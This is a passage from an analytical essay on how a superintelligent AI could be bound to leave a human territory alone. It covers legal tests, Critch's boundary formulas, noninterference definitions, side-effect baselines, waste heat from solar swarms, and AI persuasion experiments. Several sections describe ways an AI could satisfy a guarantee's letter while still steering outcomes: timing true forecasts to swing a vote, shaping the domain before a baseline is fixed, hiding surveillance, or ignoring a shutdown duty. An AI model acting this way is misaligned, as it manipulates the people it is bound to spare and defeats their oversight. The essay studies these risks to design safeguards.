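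The no-harm test gives no clear answer. The closest rule in the Manual forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory for cyber operations with "serious adverse consequences" for another state. The experts agreed that the consequences need not be physical but could not fully describe what would make them serious, and they thought the law was unclear. Here the patients have gained years of life and the doctors have lost their work. If the AI weighs everyone's gains against everyone's losses, the pill passes, but so does any intrusion that the AI judges to do more good than harm. If the AI may not leave anyone worse off, the pill fails even if only one surgeon loses a livelihood.

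Both ways of counting also leave out the loss that matters most to a self-governing territory, which is the loss of control over its own affairs. People who can no longer look after their own health have given up some of that control, even if each of them is healthier and nobody is poorer. The no-harm test would have to count that loss separately, and someone would then have to decide how many lives it is worth.

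Publishing the pill fails the no-effect test, and so would nearly anything else the AI did. It could not publish a poem that the inhabitants might read, or build anything in space large enough for them to see. Even if it kept the recipe secret, inhabitants who believed that a nearby superintelligence had already found a cure for cancer would be less likely to spend thirty years looking for one themselves, so the AI would affect them just by being known to exist. A strict no-effect test would therefore require that the AI had never been built, or that everyone forget it. Patell and Guest describe a smaller version of this problem. They note that to guarantee American AI could never help crush a rival, its builders might have to stop it from assisting with useful science whose results could also serve as weapons.

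A workable guarantee would probably start with entry, which people can check, and add the Manual's protection for the functions of government. The parties could then bargain over particular effects. *Nicaragua* gives some support for specific terms. The Court found that some economic measures it had accepted under customary law went against the purpose of a 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua. It also noted that a state may stop trading when it likes unless it has promised otherwise. By the same reasoning, a domain that wanted a steady supply of medicine, or none at all, would have to write that into the guarantee.

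### Watching and modelling

A state may legally watch another country from orbit but not from an aircraft overhead without permission, although the two may take the same photograph. Jensen quotes a 1999 explanation of this difference from the US Department of Defense. Aircraft developed during the First World War, when everyone could see what they did to armies and cities, and states closed their airspace. The first satellites looked like harmless scientific instruments, and no country could have interfered with them anyway. The Department thought governments might have agreed on very restrictive rules if they had foreseen high-resolution cameras and eavesdropping equipment.

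The law on satellites rests on what states feared at the time and what they were able to stop, not on a judgement that being watched from above is harmless. The people in a domain could not stop a superintelligence from watching them, so if customary law formed around that fact, they would have no right to privacy from it.

The law on spying is also unsettled. Jensen reports that states have not treated espionage in itself as a violation of sovereignty, though they punish spies under their own laws. A majority of the Tallinn experts thought cyber espionage violates sovereignty when the spy is physically on the other state's territory. Schmitt and Vihul doubt that spying has become lawful because it is common, and quote the lawyer Quincy Wright's 1962 remark that states do it with "a sense of wrong".

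An AI that watches from outside and never acts on what it sees passes the no-entry and no-coercion tests. It passes the no-effect test only if the inhabitants don't know they are being watched, because people who think something is listening tend to speak more carefully. A no-effect test would therefore favour an AI that hides, much as Tegmark's protector god does, and the observation that passes would be the kind the inhabitants are least likely to discover.

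An AI that models a domain's inhabitants can do more than one that only watches them. With enough data, it might simulate them closely enough to predict how they would vote after a bad harvest, or which rumour would start a riot. Nothing enters the domain while it does this, but the model changes what the AI's permitted acts can achieve. Suppose it has two true and useful discoveries to publish, and it can foresee that releasing one of them in spring will make the government lose an election. It can then decide the election by choosing which to publish first. Moravec's robot companies would have had this kind of power over their customers.

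Forbidding detailed modelling of people conflicts with the no-harm test, because an AI can't avoid harming people whose reactions it can't predict. The more strictly a guarantee forbids harm, the more closely the AI must study the people it protects. A no-entry test requires much less modelling, since the AI needs to know little more than where the border runs. Anyone who dislikes a superintelligence knowing each citizen intimately has a reason to prefer this cruder test, even though it lets more harm through.

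Some people would object to being modelled even if the AI never used the models. This objection is closer to a privacy complaint than to a claim of interference, and a guarantee could ban detailed models on that ground alone. More speculatively, a simulation of a person might be so exact that it is itself a person, living outside the border, where the guarantee does not apply. The inhabitants would have trouble checking for detailed models or simulated people, because both would be on the AI's own machines.

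### Worse off than what?

The no-harm and no-effect tests both compare the domain with a baseline state. The simplest baseline, the domain as it was on the day the guarantee began, is inadequate because the inhabitants will change the domain themselves. They will have children, fall out and invent things, and if nothing changed for a century, something would have gone badly wrong. The AI would have to separate the changes it caused from those the inhabitants made, which it can't do just by comparing the domain with its original state.

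A better choice in principle is the domain as it would have been without the AI. But nobody can observe that world, and only the AI might be able to estimate it, so the inhabitants would depend on the AI for evidence against itself. AI will also have shaped the domain for years before anyone signs a guarantee. Suppose the pill had come out a decade before the signing and the doctors had already gone. Restoring the domain to what it would have been without AI would mean taking a cure away from people who rely on it and pushing some of them into medical school, which would itself be major interference.

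The remaining option is to compare the domain with what would happen if the AI did nothing from now on. An AI that already runs the power stations can do a great deal of damage by doing nothing, so this baseline isn't neutral. The end of American aid to Nicaragua raises the same question of which baseline to use, on a small scale. Ending the aid was a loss compared with the year before, but if no country owes another aid, Nicaragua had merely stopped receiving a gift, which is closer to how the Court saw it.

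Even the no-coercion test depends on a baseline. "Change your law or I will stop sending medicine" is a threat if the inhabitants are entitled to the medicine, and a hard bargain if they are not. Only a no-entry test needs no baseline, because a border is enough to apply it.

The parties could settle the matter by agreement, listing what the domain is entitled to and from what date. But an AI that expected to sign such a list could spend the preceding years arranging the domain to suit itself, for example by influencing who lived there and who governed it, and then comply with every term. Detecting this would require a baseline from before the AI had any influence, and the inhabitants would need records from that time that no AI had helped write.

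## Mathematical definitions of a boundary and its violation

Some AI researchers have tried to define a violation without a baseline, by measuring what passes between a system and its surroundings. The most developed attempt is Andrew Critch's "Boundaries" sequence, posted on LessWrong in 2022. Critch treats a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence and a national border as the same kind of boundary, so his definition should fit a protected human domain as well as a single person.

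### Inside, outside and the border between them

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. V, the viscera, is the inside of the system, and E is its environment. The boundary between them has an active part A, which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part P, which the environment mostly controls. A carries influence outward as actions, and P carries influence inward as perceptions. In a protected domain, V would include the inhabitants, their opinions and their institutions. A would include their broadcasts and exports, P would include the broadcasts and goods that reach them, and E would include the AI and everything else.

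Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) describe a similar split into "sensory" and "active" variables in work on the free energy principle, a theory of living systems associated with neuroscientist Karl Friston. Both that work and Critch's use a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Critch's version is approximate because real boundaries don't separate the two sides perfectly.

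He measures the leaks with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x while Y has the value y, p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each value separately, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result, in bits, is zero if X and Y are independent and one if Y reveals how a fair coin X landed. The conditional version, I(X;Y | Z), is how much X and Y still reveal about each other, on average, to someone who already knows Z.

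Critch's two measures are:

Infil(ϕ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(ϕ) = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

The subscript t numbers the time steps, and ϕ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, which supplies the probabilities in the formula. Infiltration is how much the present environment reveals about the system's next inner state and next actions to someone who already knows the system's present state and perceptions. Exfiltration is how much the system's present inner state reveals about what happens next outside to someone who already knows the environment and both parts of the boundary. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

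Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number, and Critch leaves open whether it is an average, an average that discounts later steps, or a maximum. The choice matters a great deal for a guarantee. If an AI broke in on one day in a century and caused one bit of infiltration, the daily average would be about 0.00003 bits, while the maximum would be one bit.

### Two true forecasts

In a numerical version of the earlier case, where an AI decides an election by choosing which discovery to publish, the domain is voting on a dam and both results are equally likely. An AI outside the domain has two true forecasts, that the dam will halve electricity bills and that its reservoir will flood 4,000 homes. Publishing only the first raises the chance of a yes vote to 90%, and publishing only the second lowers it to 10%. An observer who doesn't know the AI's plans thinks it is equally likely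 to publish either one.

Before the forecast comes out, the observer's uncertainty about the vote is one bit. Afterwards it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The forecast therefore gives the observer about 0.53 bits of information on the vote.

Critch's formula nevertheless gives zero infiltration, because the AI's influence, though large, came entirely through the permitted channel. At step 0 the AI has made its choice, which is part of E₀, but nothing has reached the domain. At step 1 the forecast is on the inhabitants' screens, which are part of P₁. At step 2 they vote, and the result is part of V₂ and A₂. The term for step 0 is zero because nothing inside the domain has yet responded to the choice. The term for step 1 is I( (V₂, A₂) ; E₁ | V₁, A₁, P₁ ). It is zero because P₁ already includes the forecast, so the record of the AI's choice in E₁ gives no further information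 about the vote. Every term is zero, and so are their average and their maximum.

The result depends on the length of a time step. If one step ran from the AI's choice to the vote, P₀ would not contain the forecast, and infiltration would be at least 0.53 bits. It would be one bit if the inhabitants remembered which forecast they had read, because their memories are part of V. Critch says later work could add a parameter for step length but doesn't think it crucial. In this example, however, step length determines whether there is any infiltration.

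Very short steps cause a different problem. An army has to cross the border before it reaches the capital. If P includes the strip of land along the border and the steps are short enough, the army is always in P before it is in V, so infiltration stays at zero throughout the invasion.

Another part of Critch's definition could cover the case of the army. He says a living system makes decisions that keep it going as a decision-maker. He represents this with a decision rule, a function that takes V, A and P at one moment and gives the probabilities of V and A at the next. To survive, the system needs an environment that doesn't wreck the rule. An army that arrested the government would probably wreck it. Critch does not count every crossing as a violation. If two single-celled paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, neither violates the other as long as each is following its own decision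 rule.

The forecast passes this check too, because the voters read it, thought about it and voted in their usual way. A slow campaign that changed how they think might also pass, because almost any behaviour, even a brainwashed person's, can be described as a response to inner states and perceptions. Ruling this out would require restricting which rules count, and Critch leaves that open. His informal view is stricter. In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he says that an AI can violate a person's boundary by "messing with the human's perceptions" in ways that reduce their autonomy to correct the AI, but his formula has no term for this.

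Finally, suppose everyone knows that the AI wants the dam and will certainly publish the forecast about electricity bills. Because its choice is certain, it carries no information. Even the ordinary mutual information between forecast and vote is zero, although the AI has raised the chance of a yes vote from 50% to 90%. Detecting that influence requires comparing the vote with what would have happened without the forecast, so a baseline is needed after all.

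### Boundaries as a safety criterion

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and until recently directed the British government research programme Safeguarded AI, wanted to use boundaries to decide which plans an AI may carry out. His Open Agency Architecture, proposed in 2022, would confine a superintelligence and release only plans for limited tasks that verifiably meet a set of safety criteria, one of which is that the plan does not violate the natural boundaries of humans. He thought this could work without the AI ever coming to value people for their own sake, even to the slight degree that Christiano hoped for.

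Dalrymple preferred boundaries to "human values" as a criterion because there is much less to specify, but they also leave a lot out. According to a 2023 explanation of his plan, the AI probably could not stop people dying of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary, but it could stop deaths from violence or pandemics. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple agreed that safety would need further specifications, such as clean air and water. He also called the single clock that Critch's formula uses for the whole world "clearly inadequate", and suggested replacing it with an ordering of which events can cause which.

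Surgery is another difficulty, because an AI that protected a patient's skin too strictly would stop an operation the patient had consented to. Dalrymple hoped that "boundary protocols", rules for opening a boundary by consent, would solve this, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics. A domain would need such rules too, at least if its inhabitants wanted to be able to ask the AI for help.

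It also matters whether the AI treats boundaries as a limit on its own conduct or as something to protect from everyone. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), a post about a bare minimum of morality for early AI systems, reports that Dalrymple considered tasking an AI with minimising boundary violations among its citizens. Its author disagreed with that approach. An AI that is only forbidden to cross a boundary itself stays out of the domain, but one that minimises violations has a reason to enter whenever one inhabitant attacks another, so it would end up policing the people it was meant to leave alone.

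These proposals date from 2022 to 2024. In January 2026, Dalrymple told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that AI development would probably converge on systems able to end the period of acute danger acceptably, and he put the remaining risk at 5–8%. He also said that keeping recognisably human systems in control of the future was an "anti-goal". This position does not rule out leaving people a territory, but it differs greatly from a plan that depends on confining the AI.

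### Whether a boundary can move

Abram Demski objected to using Markov blankets to define boundaries at all. His *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, which credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat, starts from a model of the world with a variable for each small region of space at each moment. A Markov blanket in such a model is a fixed set of variables, which works for someone who sits still or moves predictably. But if a person turns left when it rains and right when it is sunny, no fixed set of regions contains the whole person and nothing else. The modeller could instead use variables that follow the person around, but would have to locate the person first, so the blanket would not help find them.

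John Wentworth replied that any variable can serve as a blanket if it makes the inside and the outside independent, so a blanket need not be a fixed set of regions. Demski took this to allow variables such as the temperature of a person's skin, even though the skin moves, and added a note conceding that his argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption. He still thought something might be lost, because Critch's blanket has to separate inputs from outputs. That is a causal distinction, and a blanket that no longer comes from a causal model may not supply it.

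Even in its original form, the objection is weak when the guarantee protects a fixed territory. Land doesn't move around on the Earth's surface, and the Earth's orbit is predictable enough that a boundary drawn around the planet can follow it. The objection matters more if the guarantee is supposed to protect people wherever they go, or if the border moves when the inhabitants vote to settle somewhere new.

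The mathematics does not determine where the border should run, however. In *The emperor's new Markov blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticise Friston's followers for confusing the blanket as a tool for drawing inferences with the physical edge of an organism. A treaty that cited a Markov blanket as proof that the Moon belongs inside the domain would repeat the mistake. A reader of the interview with Dalrymple made the related point that the boundaries of property and towns depend partly on local law and custom. The parties to a guarantee would have to choose the border, and could then use the formula to measure what crosses it.

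### Noninterference in computer security

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave a strict definition of non-interference in *Security Policies and Security Models*, forty years before Critch. They wanted to rule out illegitimate flows of information in shared computers, such as those that handle both secret and public files. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other group later sees. This means that deleting all of the first group's inputs from any sequence of inputs and rerunning the machine must leave the second group's outputs exactly the same.

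In a protected domain, the AI would be the first group and the inhabitants the second. The forecast violates noninterference, although it doesn't count as infiltration. Deleting the AI's message returns the chance of a yes vote to 50%, so what happens inside depends on what the AI did. The original definition covers deterministic machines, so here the comparison has to be between probabilities. An AI that always publishes the same forecast also violates noninterference, because the definition compares the real history with one in which the AI was silent.

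That makes it a mathematical form of the no-effect test, and it has the same defect of allowing no degrees, so a weather report violates it as completely as a coup. It also works in only one direction. An AI that read every letter in the domain but never acted on what it read would pass, unless the parties also imposed the reverse condition. The test ignores any channel that the model leaves out, and while security engineers can list every input to a computer, nobody can do the same for a planet.

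Later work relaxed the all-or-nothing rule. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, thinks a 1992 SRI report gives the accepted extension to "intransitive" policies. Under such a policy, the first group may influence the second only through an intermediary. An encryption device between secret files and a public network is a typical intermediary. A domain could use an elected office at its border as the intermediary, to inspect everything the AI sends.

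This is an improvement because it permits trade and medicine without opening every channel. But the AI could still swing the dam vote while following the policy, by withholding one forecast and submitting another that is true, which the office then checks and publishes. To prevent this, the office would have to know that the other forecast existed and insist on seeing it.

Computer scientists have also struggled with the difference between information and influence. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argued that a rival definition called Nondeducibility was a theory of information sharing, not of information flow. He found treating causes properly "very tricky", and concluded that some models have to count the programs themselves as inputs to the system. This would suggest that a guarantee should compare the AI with a different AI, or with none, as well as comparing different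 messages from the same AI. If the comparison holds the AI's design fixed, an AI designed to favour the dam every time can look harmless.

### Baselines for side effects

Research on AI side effects starts by comparing the actual state of the world with a baseline. An agent that learns from rewards may break a vase on its way to fetch coffee because its reward doesn't account for the vase. One remedy is to penalize the agent for changing its surroundings by subtracting the distance between the actual state and the baseline from its reward. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

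The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Comparing the world with this baseline would detect a vote that the AI had swung, but it would also count every change the inhabitants made themselves as interference. In one of the simulations, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a person who would eat it. Because eating is irreversible, an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. An AI that applied the same rule to a domain would have a reason to stop the inhabitants from changing anything, which is worse than most of the interference the rule was meant to prevent.

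The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. Under this baseline, the inhabitants' own changes don't count as violations, but the forecast does, since the vote would have stayed at 50% if the agent had said nothing. However, the baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break as it would have without the agent. Taken literally, the baseline would reduce the penalty for an AI that had cured a plague in the domain at the inhabitants' request if it let the same number of people die later.

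Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing, starting from the current state of the world. Once the agent has saved the vase, the baseline is a world with an intact vase, so the agent no longer has a reason to break it. In the simulations, this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. In the protected domain, it flags the forecast as a violation only if the AI compares predictions of how the vote would go with and without publication. If the AI compares only the next moment, the only difference it finds is one page of text.

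Stepwise inaction also gives the AI no reason to undo harm it has already set in motion. Suppose the AI opens a sluice gate and the water will reach a village in a week. The AI is penalized when it opens the gate, provided the penalty counts delayed effects. After that, the flood is part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to close the gate, and closing it might even count as a new side effect. A guarantee built on this baseline would need a separate duty to repair damage.

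All three baselines also depend on how the penalty measures distance. If it counts only irreversible changes, the AI receives almost no penalty for steering the dam vote, because the inhabitants can vote again next year, although it would receive a larger one for building the dam. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead penalised an agent for altering its own ability to achieve other goals. In 2020 they found that this reduced side effects in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world, even when they generated the other goal at random. They designed the method to stop an agent from accidentally disrupting its surroundings or gaining power over them. An AI could swing the dam vote without much changing its ability to do anything else, and the penalty would then be small because it measures what the AI can do, not what the inhabitants can still decide for themselves.

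## Heat, sunlight and pollution that cross the border

An AI could keep every machine out of the domain and still make it uninhabitable. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. On a planet, air and oceans carry that heat across borders, and in space it travels as infrared light. Nobody has built industry large enough for this heat to matter much, so the figures here are calculations for a simplified Earth.

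### Industry on the same planet

Some proposals leave humans and machines on one planet, as Tegmark's libertarian utopia does with its machine zones. Everyone then shares the same heat budget. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,360 watts per square metre, and the planet reflects about 30% of what falls on its disc, so it absorbs

0.7 × 1,360 × πR² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put human energy consumption in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Spread over the globe, that is 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases add.

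If AI industry released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or about sixty times present human energy use, the Earth would warm until it radiated 1% more heat into space. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature would need to rise by only about 0.25%. The Earth's effective temperature, meaning the temperature of a perfectly black ball of the same size that gives off the same amount of heat, is about 255 K (−18 °C) and would rise by about 0.6 K. Greenhouse gases keep the surface warmer, at about 288 K, and the rise there would be about 0.7 K.

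These figures leave out feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground. Using the same kind of formula, Balbi and Lingam estimated that waste heat might warm the United States and western Europe by 0.36 K by 2100, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 K. So the formula is more likely to understate the warming than to exaggerate it.

Balbi and Lingam consider rapid warming of about 6 K, which might make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and warming of about 42 K, which might cause the planet to lose much of its liquid water. The table uses their formula to calculate the waste heat needed for each.

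| Waste heat, as a multiple of human energy use in 2022 | Extra heat per square metre | Surface warming | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 W | 0.01 K | Negligible |
| 60 | 2.4 W | 0.7 K | Nearly as much heating as from human greenhouse gases |
| 500 | 20 W | 6 K | Possible collapse of biodiversity |
| 4,300 | 170 W | 42 K | Possible loss of liquid water |

Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era, and at that rate it would take two centuries to grow sixtyfold. If AI industry's energy use started at the present human level and doubled every year, it would reach the second row in six years, the third in nine and the last in twelve. Nobody knows how fast such industry would grow, but people in a domain could have very little time between noticing the problem and losing their crops.

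The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. A solar panel on the ground uses light that would mostly have become heat anyway, so it warms the planet only because it is darker than what it covers. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, it adds at most about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it collects. Fusion reactors and power beamed down from space add the full watt. A guarantee that limited the AI's energy use would therefore be a poor substitute for one that limited its heat.

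Moving the factories away from the Earth helps much more. If they were as far away as the Moon and radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive only about 7 parts in 100,000 of their heat. They could then release nearly a million times present human energy use before the Earth received the 1% in the example. Moravec's plan to move heavy industry into space would solve the heat problem until the industry used a sizeable part of the Sun's output.

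### Collectors around the Sun

Yudkowsky imagined a Dyson sphere with a gap for the Earth. That gap would be harder to keep open than a hole in a solid shell. According to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), the physicist Freeman Dyson considered a solid shell "mechanically impossible" and had in mind a swarm of objects on independent orbits. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than the Earth does, so each one would have to turn edge-on whenever it passed between the Earth and the Sun.

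Even with a perfect gap for sunlight, the swarm's heat would still reach the Earth from the collectors around the gap. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a Dyson sphere has to radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless some leaves in another form, such as radio waves. If the swarm used practically the whole output of the Sun and radiated the heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive its usual sunlight through the gap and the same power again as infrared.

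If the Earth absorbed the same share of both, it would take in twice as much power as now, and its effective temperature would rise by a factor of the fourth root of 2:

255 K × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 K

That estimate is probably too low. The Earth reflects 30% of sunlight, mostly from clouds and ice, but clouds and ice reflect very little of the infrared that a warm object gives off. If the Earth absorbed all the infrared, it would take in about 2.4 times its present power, and its effective temperature would be about 318 K. A very hot swarm close to the Sun would radiate at shorter wavelengths, which clouds reflect better, so the true figure might lie between the two estimates.

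The Earth's surface is now 33 K warmer than its effective temperature. If that difference held, the surface would average at least 336 K, or 63 °C. Infrared absorbed high in the air would warm the ground somewhat less than this estimate, while extra water vapour would trap more heat. Finding the exact figure would take a climate model, but no one could farm on such a planet. Closing the gap to block the sunlight would leave the Earth dark, and if it absorbed all the infrared, it would still be warmer than it is now.

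Peters (2025) reached a similar conclusion for a different arrangement in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. He found that a sphere of solar panels around the Sun that stayed cool enough to work well would have to extend beyond the Earth's orbit for life on Earth to survive. According to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?*, he calculated that a complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would warm the Earth by 140 K. A simple estimate supports this figure, since a shell at that distance that absorbed all the sunlight and radiated it outward would settle at about 394 K, 139 K above the Earth's effective temperature. Peters also described a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun that would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

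An AI that wanted the Sun's whole output would therefore have to steer its waste heat as well as leave a gap. To keep the warming to 0.6 K, it would have to cut the infrared reaching the Earth to about 1/140 of what would arrive if the heat spread evenly in all directions. It might point its radiators away from the Earth, though the Earth's direction changes all year. It could also release the heat far away. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes collectors close to a star that send their energy, perhaps by laser, to factories elsewhere. If the factories were about as far out as Neptune, thirty times the Earth's distance from the Sun, their heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.1 K.

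Nobody has worked out how much an AI would lose by redesigning its whole industry to protect Earth's climate, but it could easily be far more than the few parts in ten billion of the Sun's output that reach Earth. An AI with a slight preference for sparing the Earth might give up that sunlight but refuse to make that change for one planet.

### The smelter at Trail

States have long dealt with a small version of this problem. Sulphur dioxide from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged vegetation in Washington State. Neither the company nor the Canadian government had to send anyone into the United States to cause the damage.

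The United States and Canada agreed in 1935 that Canada would pay $350,000 for damage the Trail smelter had caused before 1932 and that a tribunal would settle the rest. The tribunal had one American member, one Canadian member and a Belgian chairman, and each government named a scientist to assist it. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reprints both of the tribunal's awards. In 1938 the tribunal found that the damage had continued, but it thought the data too poor for a permanent ruling on the smelter's future and ordered further study. In 1941 it held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

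The arbitrators then wrote the operating rules themselves. They capped the sulphur the smelter could release each hour, with a lower cap when the wind blew towards the border or the air was still. They also kept automatic gas recorders running in the valley. The smelter had to cut its emissions during the growing season if the wind was unfavourable and the recorder at Columbia Gardens, six miles away, showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for forty minutes. If the governments later disagreed about changing the rules, a commission of scientists would decide.

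A guarantee could copy much of this arrangement. The caps applied at the chimney, and the smelter had to obey them whether or not anyone could show that its fumes had killed a particular tree. The most useful recorder for warning of drifting smoke stood on the Canadian side, where it could detect the gas before it reached the United States. A domain might also need instruments outside its border, and the guarantee would have to let humans install and service them there.

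### Notice without a veto

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, extended the same idea to hazardous activities in general in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries*. The articles have not become a treaty. Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) recounts that the General Assembly took note of them. In 2015 the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no agreement based on them.

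The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing "significant" harm in another state through their physical consequences. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and measurable bad effect on, for example, health, farming or the environment. Warming the whole planet by 0.6 K would very probably qualify. The free cure that closes a domain's hospitals would not, because the Commission excluded harm that comes from economic and social policy.

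A state planning such an activity has to assess the risk, warn the states that may be harmed and send them the technical information. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before authorising the activity, and consult them if they ask. If the talks fail, the state may go ahead without their consent, provided it takes their interests into account.

Industry that doubles every year would grow by 41% during a six-month review. Notice therefore has to come before construction and cover the planned growth, or the domain's residents will be commenting on a smaller project than the one that is built.

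The lack of a veto is worse for a domain than for a state. The Commission wants the parties to reach an "equitable balance of interests", which includes weighing the importance of the activity against the harm it might cause. A superintelligence that hopes to use the whole output of the Sun could claim that its project is worth billions of times more than everything on Earth, and if the parties accept its way of measuring value, the balance will always go against the domain.

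The Trail arbitrators also considered a case that favors the domain, in which Georgia sued over fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee. The US Supreme Court said that Georgia had "the last word" on whether its mountains would keep their forests, even if insisting on them did its own citizens more harm than good. The Court thought it had less freedom to weigh the two sides' losses than in a dispute between private parties. Applied to a domain, this rule would set fixed limits that the AI could not exceed, however much it stood to gain.

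Another American case had the opposite result. Missouri failed to stop Illinois from polluting a river, partly because Missouri's own towns did the same. Similarly, an AI that added 2.4 watts of heat per square metre could answer complaints by pointing out that human greenhouse gases had already added 2.7. Whether the complaints succeeded would again depend on the baseline, and stating the guarantee's limits in numbers would leave less room for this argument.

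### Measuring what the domain cannot understand

In the Trail case, the United States had to prove its injury. The arbitrators took their standard of proof from a dispute over sewage in New York Bay, in which New York lost because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the water would be clean enough. A domain that had to meet this standard against a superintelligence would probably lose too, because the AI could always produce a study that the domain's scientists could not fault.

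The Commission's articles ease the burden of proof slightly by calling for precautions even without full scientific certainty. But they usually leave the risk assessment to whoever runs the activity, supervised by its own government, and here the AI would be both operator and government. The AI could also withhold industrial secrets, though it would have to share as much information as possible. If the domain suspected an undeclared danger, it could demand an explanation only by documenting reasonable grounds for its belief, which is hard to do for a project that no human understands.

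When states cannot settle a dispute, the articles provide for a fact-finding commission with one member from each side and a chairperson from neither. This depends on finding a neutral expert. If only one superintelligence exists, there may be nobody else who understands its projects well enough, and any other AI the domain appointed could have the same builders or interests.

A guarantee could reverse the burden of proof, so that the AI may not begin a project until it has shown that the project is safe. This rule is weaker than it sounds, because people in the domain would have to judge an argument that they may not be able to follow, from an AI that is very good at persuading people. Their approval would also make any later complaint look unreasonable.

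The inhabitants can check limits on what reaches the domain without understanding the project, because they can measure heat, sunlight and the composition of air and water with instruments they built themselves. Astronomers already look for swarms around other stars by their infrared glow, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) mentions seven small stars with unexplained excess infrared that might fit a partly built swarm. The heat from a swarm around the Sun would be far closer and impossible to miss.

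One reasonable limit on heat would be 0.1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, or about 0.24 watts per square metre. The Sun's output varies by about that percentage over its eleven-year cycle, so life on Earth is used to it. Heat released at that limit would warm the planet by about 0.06 K and equal about six times present human energy use. A separate limit would have to protect visible light, because an AI could replace sunlight with the same power of infrared, which would keep the temperature normal but kill plants.

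The Trail arbitrators refused a United States request for a fixed payment whenever the recorders' readings exceeded a certain level, because it would hamper the smelter too much. A fine would do little to deter a superintelligence. An automatic duty to shut down the source would be better, though the AI might not obey it. Shutdown would work quickly for waste heat, which escapes into space and doesn't build up over centuries as carbon dioxide does.

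Instruments give no warning of a sudden accident, such as a failed experiment on the Sun. The Commission counts a small chance of disaster as a risk that requires prevention, but people in a domain cannot estimate that chance if they cannot understand the experiment. A ban on building or experimenting within a stated distance of the Earth would at least be simple to check, and it would also have to cover the Sun.

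## Influence without entry: persuasion, trade and dependence

An AI that obeyed every physical limit in the guarantee could still end up deciding what happens in the domain, through what it told people and what it supplied. Border instruments that detect heat cannot detect an argument that changes how people vote or a cheap import that closes a factory, and the inhabitants may welcome both.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

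Nobody can test how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but researchers have tested present AI models against people who persuade others for a living or for sport. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect as the shift in opinion beyond the control group's.

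The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Selection or preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 online workers | Roughly the best tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
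| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
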